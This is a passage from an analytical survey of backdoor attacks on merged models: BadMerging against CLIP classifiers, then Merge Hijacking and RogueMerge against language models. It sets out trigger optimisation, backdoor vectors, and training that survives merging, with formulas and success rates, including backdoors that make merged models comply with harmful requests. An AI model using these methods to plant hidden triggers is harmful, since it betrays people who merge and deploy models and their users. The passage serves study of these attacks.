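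The embeddings match exactly only if the attacker and the merge creator use the same wording for the class name. If one writes "stop sign" and the other writes "stop", the embeddings will differ slightly, so the attacker will target a slightly wrong embedding. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much a different wording would weaken the attack.

The attack has the same two stages as the on-task version. Searching for the patch and training the malicious model both normally require the target task's class names, and the patch search also requires its images. Zhang and colleagues find substitutes for both the class names and the images.

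### Shadow classes

The attacker replaces the unknown class names with random ones, such as "apple" or "office", and adds the target class to the list. Zhang and colleagues call these shadow classes, and use 300 names drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker then looks for a patch that makes the base model score "stop sign" above all 300. The idea is that if a triggered image is closer to "stop sign" than to several hundred unrelated classes, it will probably also be closer to "stop sign" than to the real task's classes. Attack success rises with the number of shadow classes and then levels off.

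A simpler approach is to ignore the other classes and maximise the similarity between the triggered image and the target, $\langle \mathcal{V}(x \oplus t), \mathcal{T}(c)\rangle$. However, this lowered the merged model's average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points under task arithmetic and 1.9 under RegMean, whereas using shadow classes changed it by less than 0.1 points under both methods.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to abnormal similarity scores between images and text. This makes sense because cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between scores. Once the target's score is well above those of the shadow classes, the loss is close to zero and further training changes the model little. Maximising the raw score has no such stopping point, so training keeps distorting the visual encoder even after the backdoor works.

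### Augmenting a few reference images

The attacker replaces the unknown images with a few pictures of the target class; Zhang and colleagues use five. These reference images come from roughly the right domain, since photographs of stop signs and speed-limit signs have much in common. But if the target class is stop signs, the base model may already recognise the reference images as such, in which case they are of little use for learning how to make the model classify a different sign as a stop sign.

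Adversarial data augmentation solves this by making the base model misclassify the pictures first. The attacker crops a random part of a reference image and adds a perturbation too faint for a person to notice, chosen so that the base model assigns the crop to one of the shadow classes. The result still looks like part of a stop sign to a person, but the base model might call it an apple. The attacker then optimises the patch to turn the prediction back to "stop sign":

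$$\min_t \sum_{x' \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{aug}}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\theta_{\text{base}}}(x' \oplus t;\; c, c'_1, \dots, c'_s),\; c\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{aug}}$ contains the augmented crops and $c'_1, \dots, c'_s$ are the random class names.

In the second stage, the attacker puts the finished patch on CIFAR100 images instead of these crops and trains the malicious model to classify the patched images as stop signs, with the shadow classes as the alternatives. The backdoor therefore has to generalise from triggered pictures of fish and furniture to triggered road signs.

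### What each addition repairs

Zhang and colleagues added one component at a time and tested each version on two target classes, the car model "Acura RL" from the Cars196 dataset and an airplane cabin from the SUN397 scene dataset. The simplest version optimises the patch on the attacker's CIFAR100 images and maximises raw similarity. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Version of the attack | Car, task arithmetic | Car, TIES | Car, RegMean | Cabin, task arithmetic | Cabin, TIES | Cabin, RegMean |
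|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 91.4 | 55.9 | 42 | 98.8 | 78.4 | 67.8 |
| With reference images | 99.2 | 88 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 64.5 | 14.8 |
| With augmented reference images | 99.1 | 93.7 | 81.5 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 92.8 |
| With augmented reference images and shadow classes | 96.3 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Averaged over the three merging methods, the full attack raises success from 63 to 92 percent for the car and from 82 to almost 100 percent for the cabin. Most of the improvement comes from TIES and RegMean. Under task arithmetic, the simplest version already works on more than 90 percent of images, and shadow classes slightly reduce success on the car. There they mainly help preserve accuracy, which matters because a merge creator might discard a model that lost almost 5 points.

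Under RegMean, using unmodified reference images lowers the cabin attack's success from 68 to 15 percent, while augmenting them with random cropping and perturbation raises it to 93 percent. In a separate test with ViT-B/16, a more accurate encoder, the car attack under task arithmetic succeeded on 2 percent of images with neither step, 61 percent with perturbation alone, and 95 percent with both. Changing the colours instead of cropping didn't help. Cropping probably helps because it turns five pictures into a varied collection.

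The 2 percent seems to contradict the 99.2 percent in the table, which was achieved with unmodified reference images of the same car. Apart from the different encoder, the likely reason is that the ViT-B/16 test included shadow classes. With cross-entropy loss, a picture that the base model already classifies correctly gives almost no signal for improving the patch, whereas maximising raw similarity always gives some. If this explanation is right, an attacker who uses shadow classes to protect accuracy also needs the augmentation.

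### Results for different target classes

The main experiments used the same encoder and six tasks as the on-task experiments, but the patch covered 1.5 percent of the image instead of 1 percent. The table shows success rates in percent for one class from each benign task. RegMean gave the lowest rate of the five merging methods for every class.

| Target class | Task that contains it | Task arithmetic | RegMean |
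|---|---|---|---|
| Acura RL | Car models | 96.28 | 89.21 |
| Stop sign | German road signs | 99.06 | 92.88 |
| Bengal | Breeds of pet | 99.19 | 97.93 |
| Forest | Satellite images | 99.96 | 98.92 |
| Cabin | Scenes | 99.98 | 99.48 |

For the car class, BadNets and Dynamic Backdoor each succeeded on less than 2 percent of images under task arithmetic. The merged model's average accuracy was 76.55 percent when the merge included the malicious model and 76.51 percent in the clean merge.

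When the attacker's own task was ImageNet100 or aerial scenes instead of CIFAR100, success on the car class rose to more than 99 percent under task arithmetic. With house numbers, it fell to 94 percent under task arithmetic and to between 85 and 93 percent under the other methods. The malicious model may learn a response to the patch that doesn't generalise as well from house numbers because the pictures are all rather alike, although aerial scenes are also a narrow category and worked very well.

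These tests were digital, and the patch always appeared in the same place in the image. They show that the merged model can confuse the signs, but not that a sticker on a real road sign would work from different distances and angles.

### Why similar classes are harder to attack

The car and road-sign tasks were the most resistant to attack. Zhang and colleagues explain that both contain many similar classes, such as speed-limit signs that differ only in the number, and that similar names have similar text embeddings.

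The condition for success shows why this matters. If all embeddings have length 1 and the names $c$ and $c_i$ have cosine similarity $s$, the target's lead over $c_i$ can't exceed

$$\lVert \mathcal{T}(c) - \mathcal{T}(c_i)\rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2s}.$$

The largest possible lead falls from 0.89 at a similarity of 0.6 to 0.32 at a similarity of 0.95. A patch that moves an image towards "Acura RL" also moves it towards other Acura models, so one of them may score highest instead. Shadow classes don't prevent this, because random names are unlikely to include the classes most similar to the target.

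The choice of target class within a task also matters. When Zhang and colleagues tried two more car classes under task arithmetic, the attack succeeded on 95.6 percent of images for a Porsche Panamera but only 86.82 percent for an Acura Integra Type R. They suggest that using only five reference images also contributes to this variation, since five may represent some classes better than others.

Another of their experiments casts some doubt on how important similar classes are. They built four new tasks that contained "Acura RL" but drew their other classes from different datasets, and merged a model for each in turn. This should have removed most of the similar cars, yet the success rate was between 95.8 and 97.6 percent, close to the 96.3 percent on the original car task. Two effects may have cancelled out: there were fewer classes similar to the target, but a patch optimised on pictures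 of cars now had to work on other kinds of image. The experiment does show that the attacker doesn't have to guess the exact dataset, since the same malicious model works on any of these tasks as long as the target class is included.

### The honest model resists

In an on-task attack, the malicious model replaces an honest one that would have resisted the patch. In an off-task attack, the honest model for the target task remains in the merge, so the malicious model has to overcome that model's resistance.

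In the earlier toy example, the patch started with a lead of 2 on the base model, and an honest model with coefficient $\lambda$ changed this to $2 - 10\lambda$. Suppose the malicious model adds $g\lambda$, where $g$ is the strength of its response to the patch. Under task arithmetic, with $\lambda = 0.3$ for both, the target's lead is

$$2 - 3 + 0.3g = -1 + 0.3g,$$

so the attack works only if $g$ is above about 3.3. With no malicious model, the patch fails.

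Resistance was less complete in the real experiment. With a benign CIFAR100 model in place of the malicious one, the optimised patch still made the merged model choose "Acura RL" for 48 percent of images under task arithmetic. With the malicious model, that rate doubled. When Zhang and colleagues trained the malicious model with an arbitrary patch instead, the attack succeeded on only 7 percent of images.

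The resistance may also explain why off-task attacks are more fragile than on-task ones. With the large ViT-L/14 encoder, success on the car class fell to 88 percent under task arithmetic and 79 percent under RegMean, while the on-task attack stayed above 94 percent. In the *LoBAM* experiments, switching to LoRA also weakened the off-task attack more than the on-task one at all three ranks tested.

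### Later tests on image classifiers

The original results date from 2024. In 2026, *From Parameters to Feature Space* repeated the attack with the same encoder, six tasks and car class to test a new defence. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 98.42 percent of images when the models were merged by task arithmetic.

This confirms the success rate, but the malicious model may have contributed less to it than it appears. Before any merging, the clean car model already put 79 percent of triggered images in the target class. Its accuracy on ordinary cars was only 64 percent, compared with 78 percent for the clean car model that Yang and colleagues used. A car model with more training might have resisted the patch better.

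In the same experiments, the patch changed the merged model's predictions for an average of 70 percent of images on the five tasks it wasn't aimed at, compared with 56 percent for the individual models. On road signs, the share rose from 49 to 92 percent. The paper concludes that merging spreads the trigger's effect to other tasks. But the measure counts any change, not only changes to a class the attacker wants, and the comparison is with individual models rather than a clean merge. The merged model recognised only 43 percent of ordinary road signs correctly, so its predictions may have been easy to change.

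Pawlak and colleagues concentrate on merges of models for the same task, where there is no other contributor's task to attack. They write that their methods may extend to merges of several tasks, but it remains unclear how well a strengthened backdoor vector would work on another contributor's task.

### Models that generate text

Shadow classes solve a problem that a generative language model doesn't have. Such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an output $o_1, \dots, o_n$ in response to a prompt $q$ is

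$$p(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid q) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(o_k \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{k-1}).$$

Constituent models with the same base model normally share a token vocabulary, so a fixed sentence chosen by the attacker belongs to no task's label set. The merged model can produce that sentence in response to any prompt, whereas a CLIP-type classifier can answer "stop sign" only if that name is on its list of classes. The attacker can also train the malicious model on the exact output, without guessing what alternatives another contributor will supply.

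The attacker still does not know what inputs the merged model will receive. A trigger that works in the attacker's own prompts may fail in a prompt written for another task, particularly if a benign model in the merge has learned to answer that kind of prompt with a plain yes or no. Attacks on merged language models therefore have to make the trigger work across different kinds of prompt.

*BadMerging* suggests that its two stages could apply to text generation, but leaves this to future work. The attacker would first find a trigger that produces the desired output without the malicious model, then train that model to respond to it. The first step may be harder for text than for images, because the attacker can only choose which words to put in a short phrase. A patch covering 1.5 percent of a standard image has more than 2,000 colour values that the attacker can adjust in tiny steps.

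Models that take images and write text also have open-ended output. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in these models, defines its targets as behaviours, such as refusing to answer, inserting malicious text or substituting one concept for another. With one type of image trigger, attacks on the model LLaVA succeeded 97 percent of the time when the target was refusal, but only 70 percent when it was concept substitution.

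Developers also train different parts of these models than in the CLIP case, where the text encoder is frozen and the visual encoder changes. According to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), they typically freeze the visual encoder and train an adapter that converts its output into a form the language model can use. In *BackdoorVLM*, the language model is trainable too. Merging such models would mostly combine language-model weights, so the resulting backdoors might behave more like those in merged language models.

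A shared embedding space can still help an attacker here. *Under the Skin* (2026) connects a language model that contains a text backdoor to a clean visual encoder. Because images and text enter the language model through the same hidden space, an attacker can use the text trigger's embedding to find an image that activates the same backdoor. The work concerns a single model, so it is unknown whether this would still be possible after a merge.

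## Taking control of a merged language model through one constituent

BadMerging's optimised patch already fools the public base model, so the attack depends less on the malicious constituent. In a language model, the trigger is usually a word, and a rare word has no particular effect on a model not trained to respond to it. The attacker therefore needs a large backdoor vector, which tends to damage the model.

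Yuan and colleagues presented Merge Hijacking at ACL 2025 as the first backdoor attack on merged language models. Like LoBAM, it enlarges a backdoor vector, but it adds steps to limit the damage this causes. With one malicious constituent, the attack made merged models print a fixed word in response to triggered prompts, even on tasks that other constituents contributed.

### Why the image method doesn't transfer

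In *BadMerging*, Zhang and colleagues make the model map triggered images to a class name's fixed embedding. A language model has no frozen text encoder to provide such a target. Fine-tuning changes the same layers that process the prompt, including the trigger, and produce the answer, so merging can alter both how the model recognises the trigger and how it responds.

The attacker can choose any output text without knowing other contributors' labels, but the trigger has to work in prompts written for their tasks.

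### The four steps

The attacker first collects public datasets for several tasks, called shadow datasets, and fine-tunes the base model on them twice. One run uses clean examples. The other uses the same examples with the trigger and the attacker's output added to a fifth of them. The difference between the resulting models is a backdoor vector:

$$b = \theta_{\text{shadow, backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{shadow, clean}}.$$

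As in LoBAM, the subtraction is meant to isolate the backdoor. Training on several tasks should also make the backdoored model react to the trigger regardless of the rest of the prompt.

The second step thins the vector by deleting some of its entries at random. The attacker ranks the entries by absolute size and gives each one a rank $r_j$, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. Larger entries have a higher probability of surviving:

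$$p_j = p_{\min} + r_j\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min}).$$

The attacker divides each surviving entry by its probability, so that

$$b'_j = \begin{cases} b_j / p_j & \text{with probability } p_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is meant to remove small, accidental weight changes that might interfere with the attack or with other tasks. DELLA, a similar merging method, also ranks weights by size and drops the small ones more often, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models.

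In the third step, the attacker multiplies the thinned vector by an enlargement factor $k$ and adds the result to the base model, giving $\theta_{\text{base}} + k\,b'$. Merge Hijacking trains the model on the advertised task after this step, whereas LoBAM adds its enlarged vector to a model that has already learned that task.

The last step is to fine-tune the altered base model on the advertised task, again with some triggered examples. This gives the model the skill that merge creators want and lets training repair some of the damage from the enlarged vector. If $u$ is the change that this final training makes, the malicious task vector is $\tau_{\text{adv}} = k\,b' + u$, and the merged model is

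$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,k\,b' + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,u + \sum_{j \neq \text{adv}} \lambda_j \tau_j.$$

### The orthogonality assumption

The rescaling step rests on an assumption that the thinned backdoor vector is orthogonal to the task vector of every task in the merge, including the advertised one:

$$\langle b', \tau_i \rangle = 0 \quad \text{for every task } i.$$

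If this holds, the other constituents' weight changes don't counteract the backdoor, and the attacker only has to compensate for dilution. Enlarging $b'$ also doesn't directly strengthen or reverse the weight changes that the useful tasks depend on.

Yuan and colleagues don't report measuring these angles. They cite *LoBAM*, which relies on a finding by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*. Liu and colleagues put a backdoor into a LoRA adapter for mathematics, which made the model insert one company's name into answers about another. When they removed the part of the adapter that modified the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the backdoor's success rate fell from 92.5 to 35 percent, while the mathematics score stayed at about 30 percent.

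This suggests that the backdoor and the mathematical skill depended on partly different layers. Task vectors that change entirely different layers are orthogonal, but the separation here was incomplete, since the backdoor still worked a third of the time without the feed-forward changes. A second backdoor made the model negative about a politician. Removing one component of the attention layers weakened this backdoor almost as much as removing the feed-forward part.

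There is better evidence that ordinary task vectors are close to orthogonal. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) found that they typically are when models are fine-tuned for different tasks. But a backdoor vector is a difference between two models, and such differences can be far from orthogonal to task vectors. The distances in *LoBAM* implied a cosine similarity of about −0.9 between the backdoor vector and the clean task vector. The assumption of near-orthogonality is also weaker for related tasks. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) reports that task arithmetic behaves quite differently when tasks are correlated, and that researchers have studied this case less.

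Even perfect orthogonality wouldn't guarantee that the attack works, because orthogonal changes can still alter the model's response to the trigger. The evidence for the attack therefore has to come from experiments.

### Success on three tasks

The main experiment merged Llama-3-8B models by task arithmetic, using the same three tasks as the LoBAM comparison. The malicious constituent judged whether two sentences were paraphrases (MRPC). One benign constituent matched passages to questions (QNLI), and the other detected hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, and an attack succeeded if it made the merged model output a fixed word unrelated to any of the tasks.

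The attack succeeded on 100 percent of triggered prompts for all three tasks. Yuan and colleagues got the same result with Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. The table shows percent accuracy on clean prompts.

| Base model | Merge | MRPC | QNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Clean | 77.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Malicious | 74.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Qwen-7B | Clean | 79.2 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
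| Qwen-7B | Malicious | 78.4 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Clean | 77.6 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Malicious | 75.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |

The largest loss, 3.4 points on MRPC with Llama-3-8B, amounts to 17 of the 500 test questions. A difference that small could be chance, but MRPC accuracy fell with all three base models, so the attack probably slightly reduces accuracy on its own task. A merge creator would have trouble noticing the drop without a clean version of the same constituent for comparison.

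The most useful comparison is BadNets, which Yuan and colleagues trained on MRPC with the same trigger word and output. On its own, the backdoored model printed the target word every time, but after merging, the attack's success rate was 0 percent on all three tasks and all three base models. Dilution therefore removes an ordinary backdoor from these language models, as it does from CLIP, but it does not remove Merge Hijacking's.

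The comparison with BadMerging is weak evidence about survival, because the adapted version also scored 0 percent before merging, so there was no working backdoor to weaken. Yuan and colleagues replaced CLIP's image embeddings with the language model's last hidden states, the internal values from which it predicts the next token, and left out the trigger optimisation. They attribute the failure to the feature-interpolation loss, which they consider unsuitable for this kind of model. Leaving out the trigger optimisation may also have contributed, since the original attack depended heavily on it. LoBAM survived merging at a high enough enlargement factor, but with the heavy accuracy losses described earlier.

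### What the steps contribute

The number of shadow datasets affects accuracy at least as much as it affects attack success. These results are percentages for Llama-3-8B and the same three-task merge.

| Shadow datasets | Attack success | MRPC accuracy | QNLI accuracy | Hate speech accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 60.4 | 69.8 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 90–91 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 96–97 | 73.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
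| 4 | 100 | 74.2 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

A backdoor vector from a single dataset works on 87 percent of triggered prompts across all three tasks but lowers QNLI accuracy by about 15 points. Yuan and colleagues think that a larger shadow set yields a cleaner backdoor vector. That is plausible, since more data should reduce the accidental differences between the two training runs. However, each dataset supplied 125 examples, so adding datasets presumably also added training data. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of more examples.

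Some of the shadow tasks are related to the merged ones. The shadow tasks are judging the sentiment of film reviews and whether a sentence is grammatical, detecting spam text messages, and MRPC, which is also the advertised task. QNLI and hate speech detection are the real tests of whether the backdoor carries over to someone else's task.

Leaving out the thinning step reduced attack success from 100 percent to between 33 and 34 percent and lowered MRPC accuracy by 9 points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that thinning removes noise. Such a large effect is surprising, though, because the formula scales up surviving entries to offset their risk of deletion. The expected value of $b'_j$ is therefore exactly $b_j$, so thinning leaves the vector unchanged on average and adds some randomness.

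The attack succeeded 100 percent of the time whether the thinning step kept an average of 30 or 80 percent of the entries, and also when large entries were hardly more likely to survive than small ones. It would be odd for the attack to succeed every time with 80 percent of a vector but fail on two thirds of prompts with all of it. Repeated runs would show whether thinning causes the difference, but Yuan and colleagues report only one figure for each setting.

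Skipping the final fine-tuning left attack success at 100 percent but reduced accuracy by about 4 points on MRPC, 6 on hate speech and 12 on QNLI. Yuan and colleagues say the fine-tuning mainly preserves performance on the advertised task, but these drops suggest that training on that task repairs more general damage, perhaps by teaching the altered model to give short, well-formed answers again.

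The effect of the enlargement factor $k$ is harder to interpret. On MRPC, attack success was 0 percent with no enlargement ($k = 1$), 56 percent with $k = 1.5$ and 100 percent with $k = 2$. On the other two tasks it was 100 percent throughout. MRPC was the attacker's own task and had extra backdoor training in the final step, so it is unclear why it would be the most resistant. In the tests of the other steps, success rates on the three tasks stayed within a few points of each other, so the MRPC figures may contain an error. If they do, enlargement contributed less than Yuan and colleagues suggest, and Merge Hijacking may survive merging when BadNets doesn't because of its varied shadow data or its two rounds of backdoor training.

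Too large a factor clearly harms accuracy, which fell on QNLI from 85 percent with $k = 2$ to 70 percent with $k = 3$. The final fine-tuning makes moderate enlargement tolerable but doesn't remove the trade-off between attack success and accuracy.

The attack's success also depends on the form of the trigger. A rare word worked every time, a whole sentence 87 to 88 percent of the time, a grammatical pattern about 78 percent and a pair of special characters about 55 percent. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that sentences and grammatical patterns add meaning and context that interfere with the backdoor. The rare word was the most effective trigger, but it is also conspicuous. Li and colleagues point out that trigger words, like visible patches, leave a signature in the input that defences can look for.

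An attacker can choose the advertised task fairly freely. When Yuan and colleagues used QNLI or hate speech detection instead of MRPC, the attack still succeeded every time. Scores on MRPC and hate speech detection were each about 2 to 3 points lower when that task was the advertised one than when a benign constituent handled it. QNLI scores showed no consistent loss.

### More constituents and smaller shares

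Yuan and colleagues increased the number of merged tasks from two to six, adding news topics, film reviews and emotions. Accuracy fell in both clean and malicious merges, but attack success stayed at 100 percent. They attribute part of the fall to each constituent's smaller share, which implies that they lowered the coefficients as they added models. But they don't state them, so it is unclear how much dilution the backdoor withstood.

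A separate test kept three constituents and varied the malicious one's share of the merge. The backdoor still worked well at a share of 0.2. At much lower shares it failed on most prompts, but accuracy on MRPC also fell towards chance, so a merge creator who gave the malicious model such a small share would also lose the skill they wanted from it. A share above one third lowered accuracy on the two benign tasks.

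### Merging with published models

The benign constituents in these experiments were each trained with LoRA on only 500 examples, so they probably stayed close to the base model. Models on public hubs have often had much more training, so Yuan and colleagues built a malicious version of Llama 3.1 8B and merged it with two published mathematics models, NVIDIA's OpenMath2 and one that, according to its name, was trained on 50,000 samples.

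The attack succeeded on 81.2 percent of MRPC prompts and 76.8 percent of prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The backdoored merge had an accuracy of 75.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 74.8 percent for the clean merge, and 73.2 percent on MRPC, compared with 77.8 percent. The 77.8 percent figure is the same as the clean merge's in the main experiment, which used a different base model and partners, so it may not be a separate measurement.

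These success rates are about 20 points lower than in the merges with partners that Yuan and colleagues trained themselves. Longer training could explain the drop, because it produces larger benign task vectors, which change more of the network's behaviour. But the output format and base model changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training length. A success rate near 80 percent would still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger more than once.

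The attack did better when the malicious constituent, this time advertised for GSM8K, was merged with one published coding model. The trigger worked on 97.4 percent of GSM8K problems and 93 percent of problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. On problems without the trigger, the merged model solved at least as many in each set as the clean merge did. The backdoor can therefore carry over to tasks that need long answers, although the malicious output was still a fixed string.

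### Fixed outputs and small merges

A fixed one-word output is about the easiest target for an attacker, because merging can disturb the prediction of every token. If merging lowered the probability of each target token to 0.9, a one-token output would still appear 90 percent of the time, but a ten-token output would appear only $0.9^{10} \approx 35$ percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that attack success declined as they made the target longer. They suggest that the merged tasks had taught the model to stop after a few tokens, which cut the longer outputs short.

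Making a model comply with harmful requests is harder still, because each request needs a different answer. Chen and colleagues adapted Merge Hijacking for this purpose. When they merged the malicious Llama-3.1-8B with one other model by task arithmetic, the trigger worked on 93 percent of requests. Adding one more model reduced this to 7 percent. With Gemma-2-9B, success fell from 87 to 1 percent. In three-model merges that used TIES instead, the trigger still worked on about 92 percent of requests, so the drop depended on the merging method. Zhang and colleagues also report in *RogueMerge* that the adapted attack performed poorly on generated text.

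Rescaling had another drawback in Chen and colleagues' experiments. After the first step, the malicious Llama model complied with 95 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. After thinning and rescaling, it complied with 66 percent even without the trigger, so anyone who tested its safety before merging would have noticed. With Qwen-3.5-9B, the same two steps eliminated the backdoor.

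However, Chen and colleagues' version may differ from the original. They describe the backdoor vector as the backdoored model minus the pretrained model, whereas Yuan and colleagues subtract a clean model trained on the same shadow data. If Chen and colleagues built the vector as they describe, enlarging it also amplified everything else the model had learned in fine-tuning, which could explain some of the compliance without the trigger.

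The small merges in the original experiments are typical of research on merging. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) notes that most earlier studies combined only two or three models and rarely used models larger than 7 billion parameters. But Chen and colleagues' results show that even a third constituent can matter a great deal. Merge Hijacking fixes its backdoor vector and enlargement factor before the merge, and its training does not check whether the backdoor would still work with different partners or coefficients.

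## Training the malicious model against simulated merges

RogueMerge, which Zhang and colleagues developed for language models, simulates a merge at every training step. The attacker scales down the malicious task vector, adds a disturbance to stand in for the unknown models in the merge, and adjusts the vector until the backdoor works despite both changes. In Merge Hijacking, the attacker builds the backdoor vector in advance, with no guarantee that it will survive the merge.

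BadMerging's feature-interpolation loss does something similar for images, but it mixes embeddings and assumes that mixing weights would have roughly the same effect. RogueMerge scales the weights themselves, so it doesn't need that approximation. The attacker still has to account for what the other models add to the merge.

### Why backdoors are fragile in generated text

A CLIP-type classifier makes one prediction per image, and merging can move a triggered image's embedding some distance while leaving it in the target class's region. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If merging changes one token, the rest of the answer may be completely different. Losses in token probability also multiply, as in the earlier ten-token example.

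LoBAM and Merge Hijacking both calculate a backdoor vector in isolation, without testing the text that a merged model would generate. Zhang and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons earlier attacks fail on merged language models.

Token-by-token generation can't fully explain this, though, because ordinary backdoors also fade in image classifiers. A control experiment in *RogueMerge* suggests the same. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on triggered prompts paired with the attacker's output, which trains it token by token. The trigger worked every time before merging and never afterwards, presumably because nothing in the training resembled a merge.

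### The training objective

The attacker knows neither the coefficient $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ nor the other constituents' contribution $\epsilon$, and so looks for a task vector that works for many values of both:

$$\min_{\tau_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\Big[\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{adv}} + \epsilon\big)\Big].$$

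The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the model answers triggered prompts with the attacker's chosen output. $\mathbb{E}_\lambda$ is an average over coefficients drawn at random from a range that merge creators commonly use. For each coefficient, the maximum selects the disturbance of length at most $\delta$ that harms the backdoor most.

The earlier toy example, in which the target class led by $-4 + 10\lambda$, shows why it helps to vary the coefficient. In ordinary training $\lambda$ is always 1, so the target already leads by 6 points and the loss is too small to strengthen the backdoor further. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the target trails by 1 point, so the loss stays high until the backdoor works at that coefficient too.

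Finding the worst disturbance exactly would take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a single step:

$$\epsilon^* = \delta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the weights. It points in the direction in which a small change weakens the backdoor fastest. At each training step, the attacker draws a coefficient, calculates $g$, shifts the weights by $\delta$ in that direction, and updates $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ to reduce the loss at the shifted weights.

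Two more terms preserve useful behaviour. One trains the malicious model on its advertised task at full strength, so that it performs well when a merge creator tests it alone. The other trains it on clean examples inside the simulated merge, with the disturbance included.

The real $\epsilon$ may be much longer than $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because only the part of $\epsilon$ along the directions important to the attack can affect it. They measured average cosine similarities between benign task vectors and attack vectors of −0.01 for backdoors and 0.006 for jailbreaking, so this part should be small. Like Merge Hijacking's orthogonality assumption, this gives a reason to try a small $\delta$ but doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will survive a real merge.

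### Worst-case disturbances and random noise

Adding random noise to the weights during training is simpler but works poorly, because a language model has so many weights that the noise almost never moves them in a direction that affects the backdoor.

A small disturbance $\epsilon$ changes the attack loss by roughly $\langle g, \epsilon\rangle$. The worst disturbance of length $\delta$ lies along $g$ and raises the loss by $\delta\lVert g\rVert$. A random disturbance of the same length changes it by only about

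$$\frac{\delta\,\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of trainable values. Zhang and colleagues put $d$ at about 60 million for LoRA on Llama-3-8B, which makes $\sqrt{d}$ about 7,700. The worst-case disturbance therefore affects the backdoor thousands of times more than random noise of the same length. Making the noise thousands of times longer wouldn't help, since it would ruin everything else the model does.

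Real constituents fall between random noise and the worst case. An average cosine of −0.01 is about 80 times as large in magnitude as the typical value for a random direction in 60 million dimensions, so training with noise prepares the backdoor for much less interference than it will meet. Worst-case training prepares it for too much, because it simulates constituents that push directly against the backdoor.

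Worst-case training also changes what kind of solution the attacker finds. To a first approximation, the inner maximum equals

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{adv}}) + \delta\,\lVert g\rVert,$$

so training reduces the slope of the loss as well as the loss itself. Where the slope is gentle, the backdoor can tolerate small weight changes in any direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why it also tolerates disturbances longer than $\delta$.

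They compared the worst-case search with random noise in their attack on hidden system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before users see it. With noise, whether or not they limited its length, the attack succeeded less than 30 percent of the time, while the full method succeeded 78 percent of the time. Since short random noise barely affects the backdoor, this comparison is also a rough test of varying the coefficient alone, which seems to be far from enough.

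Two existing methods for making a model robust to weight changes lowered jailbreaking success by 38 and 30 percentage points. Both disturb the full-strength malicious model, whereas RogueMerge disturbs a scaled-down version like the one a merge would contain.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern while developing SMOKE, which also trains against simulated weight changes. When they replaced the worst-case search with random changes, the trigger worked on at most 12.5 percent of requests in merged Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 93 to 94 percent for the full method. SMOKE's goal is different because its backdoor must stay inactive before the merge. Two groups got similar results on different attacks, which makes it more likely that the worst-case search is what matters.

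### Robustness to varied prompts

The second component of RogueMerge applies much the same idea to the model's inputs, to deal with prompts that the attacker didn't train on. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over all collections of prompts close to the attacker's own, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the attacker's prompts alone.

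Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Zhang and colleagues change the embeddings that represent them inside the model. Keeping the desired output fixed, they measure how quickly the attack loss rises when the embeddings move slightly in the direction that increases it most, and they penalize a rapid rise. This makes the model more likely to give the attacker's output to prompts that resemble the training prompts but are worded differently.

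Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on their approximation's error, and the bound tightens as the set of nearby prompts shrinks. The proof is therefore most useful for close variations on known prompts and is of little use for prompts from an entirely different task.

### Backdoor results

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge four models based on Llama-3-8B, each trained on 20,000 examples. The malicious model's task was following instructions, and the three benign models' tasks were mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. An attack succeeded if the merged model's answer contained the exact web address the attacker had chosen. In-domain prompts came from the malicious model's task, and out-of-domain prompts came from the other three.

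The table gives attack success rates in percent after merging. Before merging, the backdoor worked every time with all three of the older methods.

| Attack | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Merge Hijacking | 0 | 0 |
| LoBAM | 13 | 38.7 |
| RogueMerge | 100 | 99 |

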